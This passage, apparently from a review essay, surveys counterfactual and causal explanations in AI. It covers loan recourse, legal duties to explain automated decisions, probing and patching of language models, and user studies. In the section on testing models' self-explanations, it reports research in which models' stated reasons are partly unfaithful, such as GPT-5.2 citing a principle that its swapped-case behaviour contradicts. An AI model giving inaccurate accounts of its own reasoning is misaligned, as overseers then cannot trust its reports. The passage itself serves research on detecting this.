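3. Prediction: savings become $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the total is $85,000 + $140,000 = $225,000.

The applicant needs a rise of only $10,000, not $25,000, because each extra dollar of salary adds $1 directly and $1.50 through savings. Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions instead of forms:

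min over A: cost(A; x), such that h(F_A(F⁻¹(x))) ≠ h(x).

Here x is the person's form and h is the lender's model. F⁻¹ recovers the background values, and F_A runs the equations after action A changes them. If cost means the size of a change relative to the input's range, the rise has about half the cost of adding $5,000 to savings.

Advice based on the nearest form can also fail completely. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a model of rice yields might predict a better harvest for a paddy at a higher altitude. But moving uphill also lowers the temperature by about 1°C per 100 metres, which could cancel the gain. They prove that changing only the listed entries guarantees the intended form only when none of those entries affects another input.

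They also tried their method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938, the nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. The action that required the least effort was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which also shortened the repayment period. Across 50 people with unfavourable predictions, advice based on the nearest counterfactual required 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another. However, these figures depend on the causal structure the researchers assumed and on how their measure of effort weighs years of waiting against dollars of credit.

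A causal model also helps distinguish the actions people can take from their possible effects. People can't directly set their own credit score, but it may rise after they save more. Actions can also add to existing causes instead of replacing them. For example, someone who borrows money from family can still save 30% of their salary.

### Improving instead of gaming

Karimi and colleagues' method still aims only to change the prediction. If deleting the missed payment were Ana's easiest option, the method would recommend it. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup argue in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) that advice should improve the target, the actual outcome that the model predicts.

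In their example, a hospital uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. In the made-up equations, 91% of vaccinated visitors are free of Covid, compared with 9% of unvaccinated ones, and symptoms match infection 95% of the time. The model admits everyone without symptoms. Suppressing symptoms takes less effort than getting vaccinated, so a method that aims to change the prediction recommends something like cough drops, which get the visitor admitted without making them any less likely to have Covid.

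König and colleagues instead put the target into the causal model and proceed as follows:

1. For each possible action, calculate the probability that the target will be favourable afterwards, given what we know about the person.
2. Discard the actions for which this probability is below a chosen level, such as 95%.
3. Recommend the cheapest action that remains.

Only actions that affect a cause of the target can pass the second step. The probability can describe a group or an individual. In the example, vaccination would leave 91% of all visitors free of Covid. The other 9% are people whose infection status is the opposite of what their vaccination status suggests. An unvaccinated visitor with symptoms is very unlikely to be one of them, so the equations imply a 99.5% chance that vaccination would leave this visitor free of Covid. Calculating this individual probability requires the full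 equations, while the group probability requires only data, a diagram of which variables affect which, and the assumption that no unrecorded factor affects two of the variables.

König and colleagues tested several methods on simulated data. In one dataset, an employer predicts whether programmers are senior-level from their education, experience and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The table shows the results for the individual versions with a target of 95%. "Causal recourse" is a later version of Karimi and colleagues' approach, and the refitted models are alternative models trained on the same data.

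| Method | Applicants who became qualified | Accepted by the original model | Accepted by refitted models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Improvement-focused recourse | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |

The first two methods told applicants to polish their GitHub profiles, and the third told them to get a degree or more experience. Following the third method's advice took about 100 times as much effort as following causal recourse, on a scale that the researchers chose. They conclude that other models are unlikely to accept applicants who follow advice for gaming the original one. This seems too strong, since even in this table most refitted models did accept them. In a simulation of Covid screening, refitted models accepted nearly everyone who had followed such advice. The tests also gave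 the methods correct causal knowledge, which a real bank would rarely have.

The stronger argument for improvement is about whether the bank guarantees the loan. If it guarantees a loan to anyone who deletes a missed payment, it commits itself to misjudging people like Ana. If it gives no guarantee, she may delete the entry for nothing. König and colleagues accept, though, that gaming can be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose.

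It is less clear what a bank should do when an improvement doesn't change the prediction. In *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021) allowed only actions that improve both the actual outcome and the prediction. By that standard, the bank couldn't advise Ana simply to pay off her debts. In the 2022 paper they drop the requirement, because it would withhold useful advice just because the model's prediction doesn't reflect the improvement. They want the bank to improve its predictions instead.

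They prove that an accurate model's predictions will, on average, reflect such improvements, provided that no unrecorded factor affects both an input and the target. Ana's debts are such a factor. If the lender recorded debts, the best prediction of default would depend on them and not on the missed payment, and paying off her debts would get her the loan.

### When many people follow the advice

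If all 500 applicants with a missed payment had it deleted, the default rate among people with clean records would rise from 7.3% to 12%. Everyone would have a clean record, so the lender could no longer use the record to predict default, and a new model would not score clean records higher. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies advice that stops working when many people follow it. In its example, a company rejects a software engineer, who could earn a master's degree or contribute more often on GitHub. The degree teaches skills that will probably still raise an applicant's score under later models. But people can generate GitHub activity automatically, and if many do, later models may give it no weight.

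They prove that advice stays valid if, once we know an applicant's new inputs, knowing which action produced them tells us nothing more about whether the applicant is qualified. Actions that change an effect of the target, such as GitHub activity, can violate this condition. So can actions that depend on such an effect, for example when a company uses an applicant's past GitHub activity to decide how much extra training to recommend. In their simulations, following counterfactual explanations or causal recourse often made the advice invalid, while improvement-focused recourse remained valid in a wide range of cases.

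Lenders could also make gaming less rewarding by changing the model instead of the advice. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup object that inputs people can game are often good predictors, so relying on them less may reduce accuracy. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, design the model and the advice together. In their set-up, applicants take the action that raises their score most after subtracting its cost, and the lender then refits the model to the applicants as changed by those actions. They prove that repeating this leads to a model that refitting no longer changes, provided that applicants don't respond too strongly. In their experiments, including some on real credit data, taking causes into account reduced the incentive to game the model. The advice is still designed to raise the score, so applicants improve only to the extent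 that the model gives higher scores for improvement.

People's circumstances may also change before they reapply. Ana could pay off her debts and then lose her job. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, criticise earlier work for treating the second application as a counterfactual version of the first. They instead let some hidden conditions carry over while others change. Under certain assumptions about how much carries over, data on single applications are enough to estimate the effect of an action. With records of the same people before and after acting, they can also test their statistical model of how the hidden conditions at the two applications are related, and they offer a method that works without that model.

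### Stating what must stay the same

Even correct causal advice can mislead someone who doesn't know its assumptions. In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Sander Beckers extends the salary example with an initial deposit, so that savings equal the deposit plus 30% of income. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and a deposit of $25,000 has $40,000 in savings and qualifies for the loan. If the bank says that this income and deposit are enough, the applicant may spend $20,000 of the savings, and the bank will then refuse the loan.

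Beckers distinguishes three senses in which some values can be sufficient for an outcome:

- They are weakly sufficient if the outcome follows when we set them and leave everything else alone. The income and deposit are sufficient in this sense.
- They are directly sufficient if the outcome follows whatever happens to the other variables. Savings of $45,001 guarantee the loan at any income.
- They are strongly sufficient if the outcome follows as long as nobody interferes with certain named variables. The income and deposit are sufficient in this sense if the applicant leaves the savings alone.

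Beckers's definition of a sufficient explanation uses the third sense, so it includes a list of variables to leave alone. A counterfactual explanation compares two sufficient explanations with different outcomes. For the applicant who earns $75,000, one such explanation is that a salary of $85,000 would have been enough, given the same deposit and as long as savings still follow from income. An actual cause is part of a sufficient explanation that contains nothing superfluous, where some other value of the cause would not have worked as well. For example, an income of $250,000 secures the loan by itself, while $200,000 would not. This is useful to know for someone thinking of taking a lower-paid job and spending their savings.

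If no input affects another, the three senses of sufficiency coincide, so the distinction is easy to miss. Beckers also assumes that the predictive model and the causal model of the world classify every case the same way. Ana's case violates this assumption, because paying off her debts makes her a good risk, but the predictive model still classifies her as a bad one.

*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) gives a medical example of a counterfactual that ignores causes. A patient's multiple organ failure causes a cardiac arrest, which causes death. Removing the cardiac arrest from the record might change a model's prediction to survival. But the altered record still includes the organ failure, which would cause the cardiac arrest.

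Counterfactuals can also miss a cause. In another of their examples, a blood transfusion triggers a fatal allergic reaction. Without the reaction, the patient would have died of high potassium instead. The counterfactual "Without the reaction, the patient would have survived" is therefore false, even though the reaction caused the death. The Halpern–Pearl definition counts the reaction as a cause, because its test can hold fixed the fact that high potassium did not kill the patient.

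Yaacov and colleagues' method looks for similar sequences of events that could occur and would lead to a different prediction. It then finds minimal sets of changed events and assigns more responsibility to events in smaller sets. On 22 datasets, its explanations were generally shorter and more stable than those of two popular attribution methods. But it may have to learn which sequences are possible from past records, which don't include everything that could happen. Restricting the search to familiar sequences also isn't always desirable. A doctor deciding whether to treat the cardiac arrest needs to know what would happen if the arrest stopped and the organ failure continued.

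### Using models to look for causes

The philosophers Carlos Zednik and Hannes Boelsen argued in 2022 that explanations of models can help scientists discover causes. If an accurate model relies on some input, scientists can hypothesize that the input affects the target and then test that hypothesis. Carloni and colleagues identify this as one of three main views of how causality and explainable AI relate, but they prefer the view that causal knowledge should come first.

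Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues object that Zednik and Boelsen are vague about how the model connects to the phenomenon, and hold that, without further assumptions, explanations of models reveal only associations in the world. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez similarly distinguishes the cause of a prediction from the cause of a real event. A model can be used to find the cause of a real event only if its inputs reflect the causal structure of the world.

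Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues illustrate their approach with data on Portuguese students. In a simple linear model, each extra point in Portuguese is associated with 0.77 more points in mathematics (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). A neural network that uses all the recorded facts about the students predicts their mathematics grades better, reducing the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9. Its internal numbers don't correspond to anything about the students, but a researcher can still use a conditional plot to estimate how the two grades are associated. Neither model shows whether better teaching in Portuguese would raise mathematics grades.

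The objection is weaker if scientists treat explanations only as a source of hypotheses to test. A scientist with an accurate model of default might suspect that missed payments cause default. An experiment that deleted the entries of randomly chosen applicants would refute this, because 12% would default in both groups. A more serious limit is that the model could not have suggested debts, the real cause, because nobody had recorded them.

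### What the law asks for

European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people in her position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling her to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result could be enough, but giving her only a complex formula would not. A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

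In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to state the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender that uses a scoring system may choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or of those who only just passed. This method resembles feature attribution, since both compare the applicant with an average.

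Ana's bank could follow the European court's suggestion by telling her that it would have approved her without the missed payment. An American notice might list her income and the missed payment, but the stricter lender could send the same notice, so she wouldn't learn whether she had to change one entry or both. Neither explanation would mention her debts, because the model doesn't use them.

Such explanations still help people who want to contest a decision. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup imagine a visitor who is turned away from an event because a model associates their country of origin with Covid. If the visitor is told that a different country of origin would have lowered their predicted risk, they can't use this as advice, but it gives them good grounds for a complaint.

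Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan criticised both kinds of explanation in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). Both kinds highlight only a few inputs, and their usefulness depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook. One is that a change on the form corresponds to a clear action in the world. For example, a better-paid job raises a person's income but also resets their length of employment, which could lower their score. Another is that the data alone can show how changes in different inputs compare, although the spread of incomes among applicants is a poor guide to how hard it would be for Ana to earn more. The explanations also depend on the model staying the same and on the inputs mattering only to this decision. Ana might save for a deposit by cancelling her health insurance, and the explanation would contain no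 warning against it.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan also point out that choosing which inputs to mention gives lenders considerable power over what applicants do next. A lender could use that power well by suggesting the change that would be easiest for Ana. To identify that change, it would have to find out much more about her life, so an explanation meant to respect her autonomy would reduce her privacy.

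## Associative and counterfactual evidence about language models

A bank could also give Ana's application to a language model and ask whether to lend. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and here it would predict a word such as "approve" or "refuse". Nobody wrote its rule down, so researchers have no short equation to consult. They can still study the prompt, which is the text the model receives, and the activations, which are the numbers it computes at each layer. They can also ask the model why it answered "refuse" and test the reply.

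### Reading an internal state and replacing it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. For example, they run a language model on film reviews, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict from them whether a review is positive. They change nothing in the model, so the result is associative evidence.

Ana's original lender shows how a probe can mislead. Suppose its program computes one internal value for whether the income is low and another for whether there is a missed payment. A probe given only the income value can guess "rents" when the income is low and "owns" otherwise. It will be correct for 1,500 of the 2,000 applicants, or 75%, compared with 55% for always guessing "owns". An observer might conclude that the program represents housing, though it never reads the housing entry.

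Activation patching replaces part of an internal state with the same part from another input and lets the model finish. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate the procedure like this:

1. Run the model on "Mary gave a book to John. Mary gave a pencil to" and record its activations.
2. Run it on the same text with the names swapped.
3. Run it on the first text again, but give one attention head (a component that moves information between words) its output from the swapped text.
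4. See whether the answer moves from "John" towards "Mary".

If changing an attention head changes the model's answer, this is interventional evidence. Similarly, in the lender's program, replacing Ana's income with the higher income of Dina, who was approved, turns Ana's refusal into an approval.

A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret. At the stricter lender, which refuses anyone with a low income or a missed payment, the same patch leaves Ana refused because her missed payment is enough for a refusal. Large networks often have such back-ups. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites a "hydra effect", in which disabling a component that seemed important in earlier tests makes no difference because other parts of the network do the same job.

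### An intervention on the prompt

Researchers can also intervene by changing only a model's input. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had one AI model look for odd behaviour in another and test possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google, had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving it as 2 to 9. With the parameters renamed "a" and "b", it got the range wrong in 1 of 30.

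These rates measure the effect of an intervention. They don't directly show whether a particular wrong response would have been right under the new names, which is a counterfactual question, because each run of Gemma uses fresh random draws. But the effect is large enough to nearly settle that question. If the rates are the true probabilities, at most 1 in 26 of the wrong responses would have been wrong under the new names too.

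Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether reading activations helps to predict the effects of such edits. An AI agent saw a transcript and a proposed edit, and judged whether the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also consult one of three tools that describe activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their descriptions usually mentioned what the edit would change and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For one tool, an explicit causal statement appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The study left out tools that intervene on the model, since these could come close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict.

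### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some appeared significant by chance.

Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, a language model from 2018, after replacing its learned weights with random numbers. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance on sentences it had not trained on, even though the network itself had learned nothing.

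The salmon's response was noise, but the probe's success on new sentences suggests that it found real information. That information comes from the text. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so traces of "wonderful" and "dreadful" remain in those numbers, and a probe can learn to use them.

It follows that beating chance is too low a standard for a probe. Méloux and colleagues propose training the same probe on randomised copies of the network as well, and calculating

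p = (1 + number of copies that do at least as well) / (1 + number of copies).

One study tested whether probes do better on a trained language model than on randomised copies of it, using 20 copies. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none passed this test. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. In a third, probes on the final layers of Pythia-160M estimated where places are on a map better than probes on randomised versions did. So training sometimes adds something a probe can find, but the usual comparison with guessing exaggerates how often.

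The test was not very sensitive. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 4.8%, so a layer can pass the usual 5% threshold only by beating all 20. With a standard correction for testing 12 layers, passing would require at least 239 copies. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence that BERT's training added nothing, especially as BERT's advantage over the random copies grew in later layers.

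Passing the test also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found no correlation between how well a probe can read a property and how much the model's own task depends on it. Finding out whether a model uses a property requires an intervention, but interventions can also mislead. Méloux and colleagues report a proof that existing methods for matching a network to a causal diagram can, in general, find an explanation even in a random network. They trace most of these failures to the fact that several incompatible explanations often fit all the evidence.

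### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should state which of Pearl's levels a claim about a model belongs to, and support it with evidence from that level. Rearranged slightly, their table of questions looks like this:

| Subject | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Which outputs are likely for this prompt? | How does the output change if we change the prompt? | Would this run have ended differently with another prompt? |
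| Activations | – | How does the output change if we overwrite a layer's activations? | Would this output have differed if the layer's activations had been different? |
| Features (patterns in the activations) | Which features does this prompt activate, and which outputs go with them? | What changes if we strengthen or remove a feature? | Would this behaviour have occurred without the feature? |
| Weights | – | Does editing the weights change the behaviour as intended? | Would this prompt have led to another output if the weights had stored different knowledge? |

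If the activations at one layer of a language model predict which harmful requests it refuses, a researcher may say that refusal can be read from that layer. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may add that the layer affects refusals under the conditions tested. Neither result shows what would have stopped the model from answering a particular harmful request.

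Evidence from the right level may still fit several explanations. For example, adding a pattern to a model's activations may reliably make the model more polite, but it may also change the model's tone in other ways, and a different pattern might work equally well. The experiment shows that the pattern can control politeness, but not whether the model itself uses that pattern to represent politeness.

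Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often claims go beyond their evidence. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method supports (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). In a typical case, a paper reported patching results and called the components "the circuit" for a task.

Joshi and colleagues admit several limits. AI models classified the claims, and people checked only part of the work. Different models' ratings of how strong a claim was agreed only moderately, and the models may share biases from similar training data. Researchers also often write that a model "encodes" something when they mean only that a probe can read it. Leaving out the 12 cases that rest purely on such wording lowers the figure to 47%. They warn against treating the figure as evidence that the underlying findings are wrong.

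Another problem with their scoring is that it puts "the circuit" at the counterfactual level because the phrase implies that there is only one. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat uniqueness as separate from the level of a claim, which seems right. So some of the gap they measured is not between interventions and counterfactuals.

They also call counterfactual claims about models "largely unverifiable", which seems too pessimistic for claims about a single run. As with Ana's form, nothing is hidden if we keep the prompt and any random draws the same, so we can rerun the model with one activation replaced and see what it would have produced. We need further assumptions when the claim is about what an activation stands for, such as honesty, or about prompts that nobody has tried.

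Some researchers, including Neel Nanda, would avoid these questions by judging methods on their performance in measurable tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in practice. For instance, some probes that worked on one kind of data failed on another. But testing the probes on the second kind of data would also have revealed this failure, without any theory of levels. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing is part of the solution, and that they have yet to show that their framework can predict failures in advance.

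### Testing the reasons a model gives

If a language model's explanation for refusing Ana is her missed payment, we can delete the missed payment and ask again. Researchers often run a similar test by adding a hint, in the form of a suggested answer, to a question and then removing it. If the model's answer changes, the hint affected it, and an accurate explanation should have mentioned the hint. Success in such tests may not carry over to other questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that gained 35 percentage points in a setting with hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

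Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead measured whether a model's explanation helps others predict what it will do in a similar case. If predictors are right with probability A without the explanation and B with it, the score is

(B − A) / (1 − A).

Raising accuracy from 80% to 84%, for example, removes a fifth of the errors and scores 0.2. The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and used 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease and income. The cases in most pairs differed in only one or two recorded facts, so an explanation that cited a mere correlate would often have led to wrong predictions. Five language models, including some of the 18, made the predictions.

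Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

However, between about 6% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the principle it had stated can't have been its whole reason.

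Such scores depend on the test. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also finds that explanations help, but how much they help varies with how researchers construct the changed questions. The instructions to the predictor matter too. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tells its predictor not to assume that the model will answer correctly, since the aim is to predict the model's answer even when it is wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects more broadly that existing tests don't suit self-explanations. For example, asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse, so the request may change the behaviour that the explanation is meant to explain.

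### Naming the smallest change

A model can also try to explain itself counterfactually, by altering the input so that its own answer would change. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested this with seven models on six datasets. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B correctly solved a word problem about a box of sweets, whose answer was 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, the model changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, and the model answered 26.

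On mathematics problems, most models' revisions produced the intended answer less than 10% of the time. The rate was much higher when the earlier conversation was still in the model's context as it solved the revised problem. That conversation contains the intended answer, so a fair test has to present the revised problem on its own.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which came before the study on prediction, tested whether models can find the smallest change to an input that would alter their answer. This is nearly impossible to check for ordinary text because there are too many possible edits. The researchers therefore used three small artificial datasets that contained every combination of values for two to four inputs. One had 1,600 houses that differed in floor area and in the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and the model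 had to predict whether each cost more than $1.5 million. By collecting a model's answer for every house, the researchers could identify the smallest change exactly.

They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. In the last row of the table, overshoot is how much further than necessary a successful change went, as a share of the greatest distance possible in the dataset.

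| | Asked for a counterfactual | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| The change altered the model's answer (income data, all models) | 97% | 36% |
| The change was the smallest possible (all data and models) | 3% | 15% |
| o3's average overshoot (income, houses, heart disease) | 16%, 42%, 50% | 2%, 1%, 2% |

Without the instruction to keep changes small, models made changes that were certain to alter the answer. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. This is like the bank telling Ana that it would have lent to her if she were a millionaire, which is true but useless to her. With the instruction, the changes were usually too small to alter the answer, as if the bank had wrongly told her that another £100 a year would have been enough.

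Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. Inconsistent answers did not explain them, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income data, where 91% of the failed changes failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic was not the main problem either, since o3 compared distances perfectly in a separate test. But in 30 written reasoning traces from one model, they found no explicit attempt to predict its own answer to the altered input. Telling that model to make this prediction raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

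A general weakness in counterfactual reasoning is another possible cause. *Executable Counterfactuals* found that models such as o4-mini were 25 to 40% less accurate on questions about short programs when they had to infer a hidden value from an earlier result. But most of the models here ran without randomness and were given every input, so they had no hidden value to infer, and their difficulty was in predicting their own answers.

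Larger models are better at editing a text so that their own answer changes, which is easier than finding the smallest edit that would change it. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. For film reviews, the success rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. Across all the tests, each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. The edits left most of the text intact, but the study did not check whether a smaller edit would have worked. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" is often enough, and that doesn't require finding the exact point at which the answer changes.

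Asking models to list the important words first and then change only those brought their edits closer to the words people had marked as evidence, but it did not consistently make the edits more likely to change the model's answer. An explanation can therefore look more reasonable to people without being more accurate about the model.

Newer models can search for minimal explanations with tools, which is a different skill from knowing their own behaviour without them. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) gave models two tools and asked for the smallest set of features that is sufficient for a decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 found it in 58% of cases, and in 75% after the prompt gained a one-sentence instruction to drop any feature not needed for the decision. Claude Sonnet 5 found it in only 50%, but 55 of its 120 replies scored zero for being in the wrong format. It was right on about 92% of the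 rest. Claude Opus 5 was right on all 21 cases it did not refuse, though these were easier than average.

Training may improve that knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues used the results of their prompt edits to train each model to predict whether a given edit would change its own behaviour. After training, the models predicted this substantially better, including for prompts from a different source and for planted hints. Training them to write full explanations had mixed results. For a single decision like Ana's, though, the bank can make the edit and run the model again, so it doesn't need to rely on the model's prediction.

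## What experiments with people show

A bank that has rerun its model can give Ana a correct explanation, but the explanation may not help her much. Whether it does depends on how people respond to explanations, and Miller's account implies a prediction. If people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and find statistics unsatisfying without a cause, they should prefer contrastive and counterfactual explanations to statistical ones, and understand and use them better.

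Researchers have used four kinds of measure, which often disagree:

- Preference: which explanation people choose or find more satisfying.
- Felt understanding: how well people think they understand the model. Researchers often ask about trust at the same time.
- Prediction: how often people can say what the model will do in a new case.
- Decisions: how good people's own choices are.

Ana might like the bank's letter and feel that she understands it, yet be unable to say whether the model would approve her sister.

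Few papers on counterfactual explanation include tests with users. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers in which only 21% included such a test, and about 7% tested the specific properties that were supposed to make a method's explanations good.

### A drink-driving app

Warren and colleagues showed 127 people the output of an app that calculates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It applies a standard formula to five inputs: units drunk, drinking time, weight, gender, and whether the person's stomach is full. In a training phase, participants judged 40 cases. After each case, they saw the right answer and a text that depended on their group. For a man who had drunk four units, the counterfactual group read that he would have been under the limit with three. The causal group read that he was over the limit because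 he drank four, and the control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the app's output for 40 new cases, without feedback or explanations.

| | Counterfactual | Causal | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 | 43 | 43 |
| Correct predictions, both phases | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust (8 to 40) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

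Half of the cases were over the limit, so someone who always gave the same answer would have scored 50%. The counterfactual group did reliably better than the control group, but its lead of 2.2 points over the causal group could easily be due to chance. A study of this size would probably miss a real difference that small. The counterfactual group reported considerably more satisfaction and trust than the causal group, although it learned at most slightly more. Warren and colleagues worry that counterfactual explanations could make people trust an app without understanding it.

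The comparison is a little unfair to the causal explanations. The counterfactual gave participants a second value (three units) and the side of the limit it falls on, while the causal explanation repeated a number that was already on the screen. Some of the counterfactual's advantage may therefore come from the extra information rather than its form.

Participants also predicted the app's output better from gender and stomach fullness, which have only two values each, than from the three numerical inputs. These were the only inputs on which they improved between the two phases, whichever explanation they received. So Ana may learn more from hearing about her missed payment than from hearing that she needed to earn another £4,000.

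### The same content in two forms

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, matched the content of counterfactual and causal explanations more closely. One group might read that Elliot would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach, and another that he was under the limit because he drank on a full one. In the first of four experiments, 177 people rated how helpful such explanations were in 16 cases and then predicted the program's output in 16 others. Some participants used the drink-driving app, and the rest used a program that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle, an unfamiliar subject.

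Participants found the counterfactual explanations more helpful, but did not predict the program's decisions any better with them. In the second experiment, participants made their own decisions instead of predicting the program's, and counterfactual explanations improved their accuracy more than causal ones did.

Celar and Byrne expected counterfactuals to convey more because people who hear one think from the start about both what happened and what would have happened. People who hear "because" initially think only about what happened. Eye-tracking supports this, since people who hear a counterfactual look at pictures of both possibilities. But the second possibility did not help people predict, although one would expect it to if it helps them decide.

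The programs were always right in these two experiments and wrong in the other two, where participants did worse with alcohol than with chemicals, the reverse of the earlier result. People who already have beliefs about drinking probably find it harder to learn what a faulty program will do.

Higher ratings without better predictions also appear in an experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, which used a simulated app for people with diabetes. Some participants received contrastive rules and others received examples of similar cases. The rules made people feel they understood the app better, and helped them more than examples did to find the decisive input. But neither kind of explanation helped people predict the app's advice, and participants tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong. Ratings and predictions cannot substitute for each other, because the opposite pattern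 also occurs. According to *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), Wang and Yin found that counterfactuals improved people's predictions but did not reliably raise their confidence.

People may also want a different counterfactual from the minimal one that most methods look for. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to explain a program's mistakes on handwritten digits and simple drawings by changing the pictures. Participants made larger changes than were needed to correct the label, bringing the picture closer to a typical example of the right class. The equivalent for a loan might be to describe an ordinary successful applicant instead of one who only just passes. Ana would then understand better whom the bank lends to, but she would know less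 about the smallest change that would get her the loan.

### Contrastive answers from software agents

Contrastive explanations should be shorter than full ones because the foil makes many causes irrelevant. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested this on programs that choose actions using stored beliefs, desires and preferences. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card, walks to the kitchen and gets coffee. A full explanation of why it fetched its card has six parts, including that Ann, whose office has a coffee machine, was out. Explaining why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's takes only two parts, that it had a card and that it prefers using its own. Across 1,000 randomly generated programs, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten parts.

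Winikoff tested whether people liked the shorter answers by analysing responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones, and a third received none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations.

- Preference: participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others. In the remaining two there was no clear preference.
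- Felt understanding: contrastive explanations scored higher in only one scenario out of six (p = 0.04). With six tests, one such result could well be chance.
- Trust: the median was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones for the robot, and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone, on a five-point scale.

Neither kind of explanation produced more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none.

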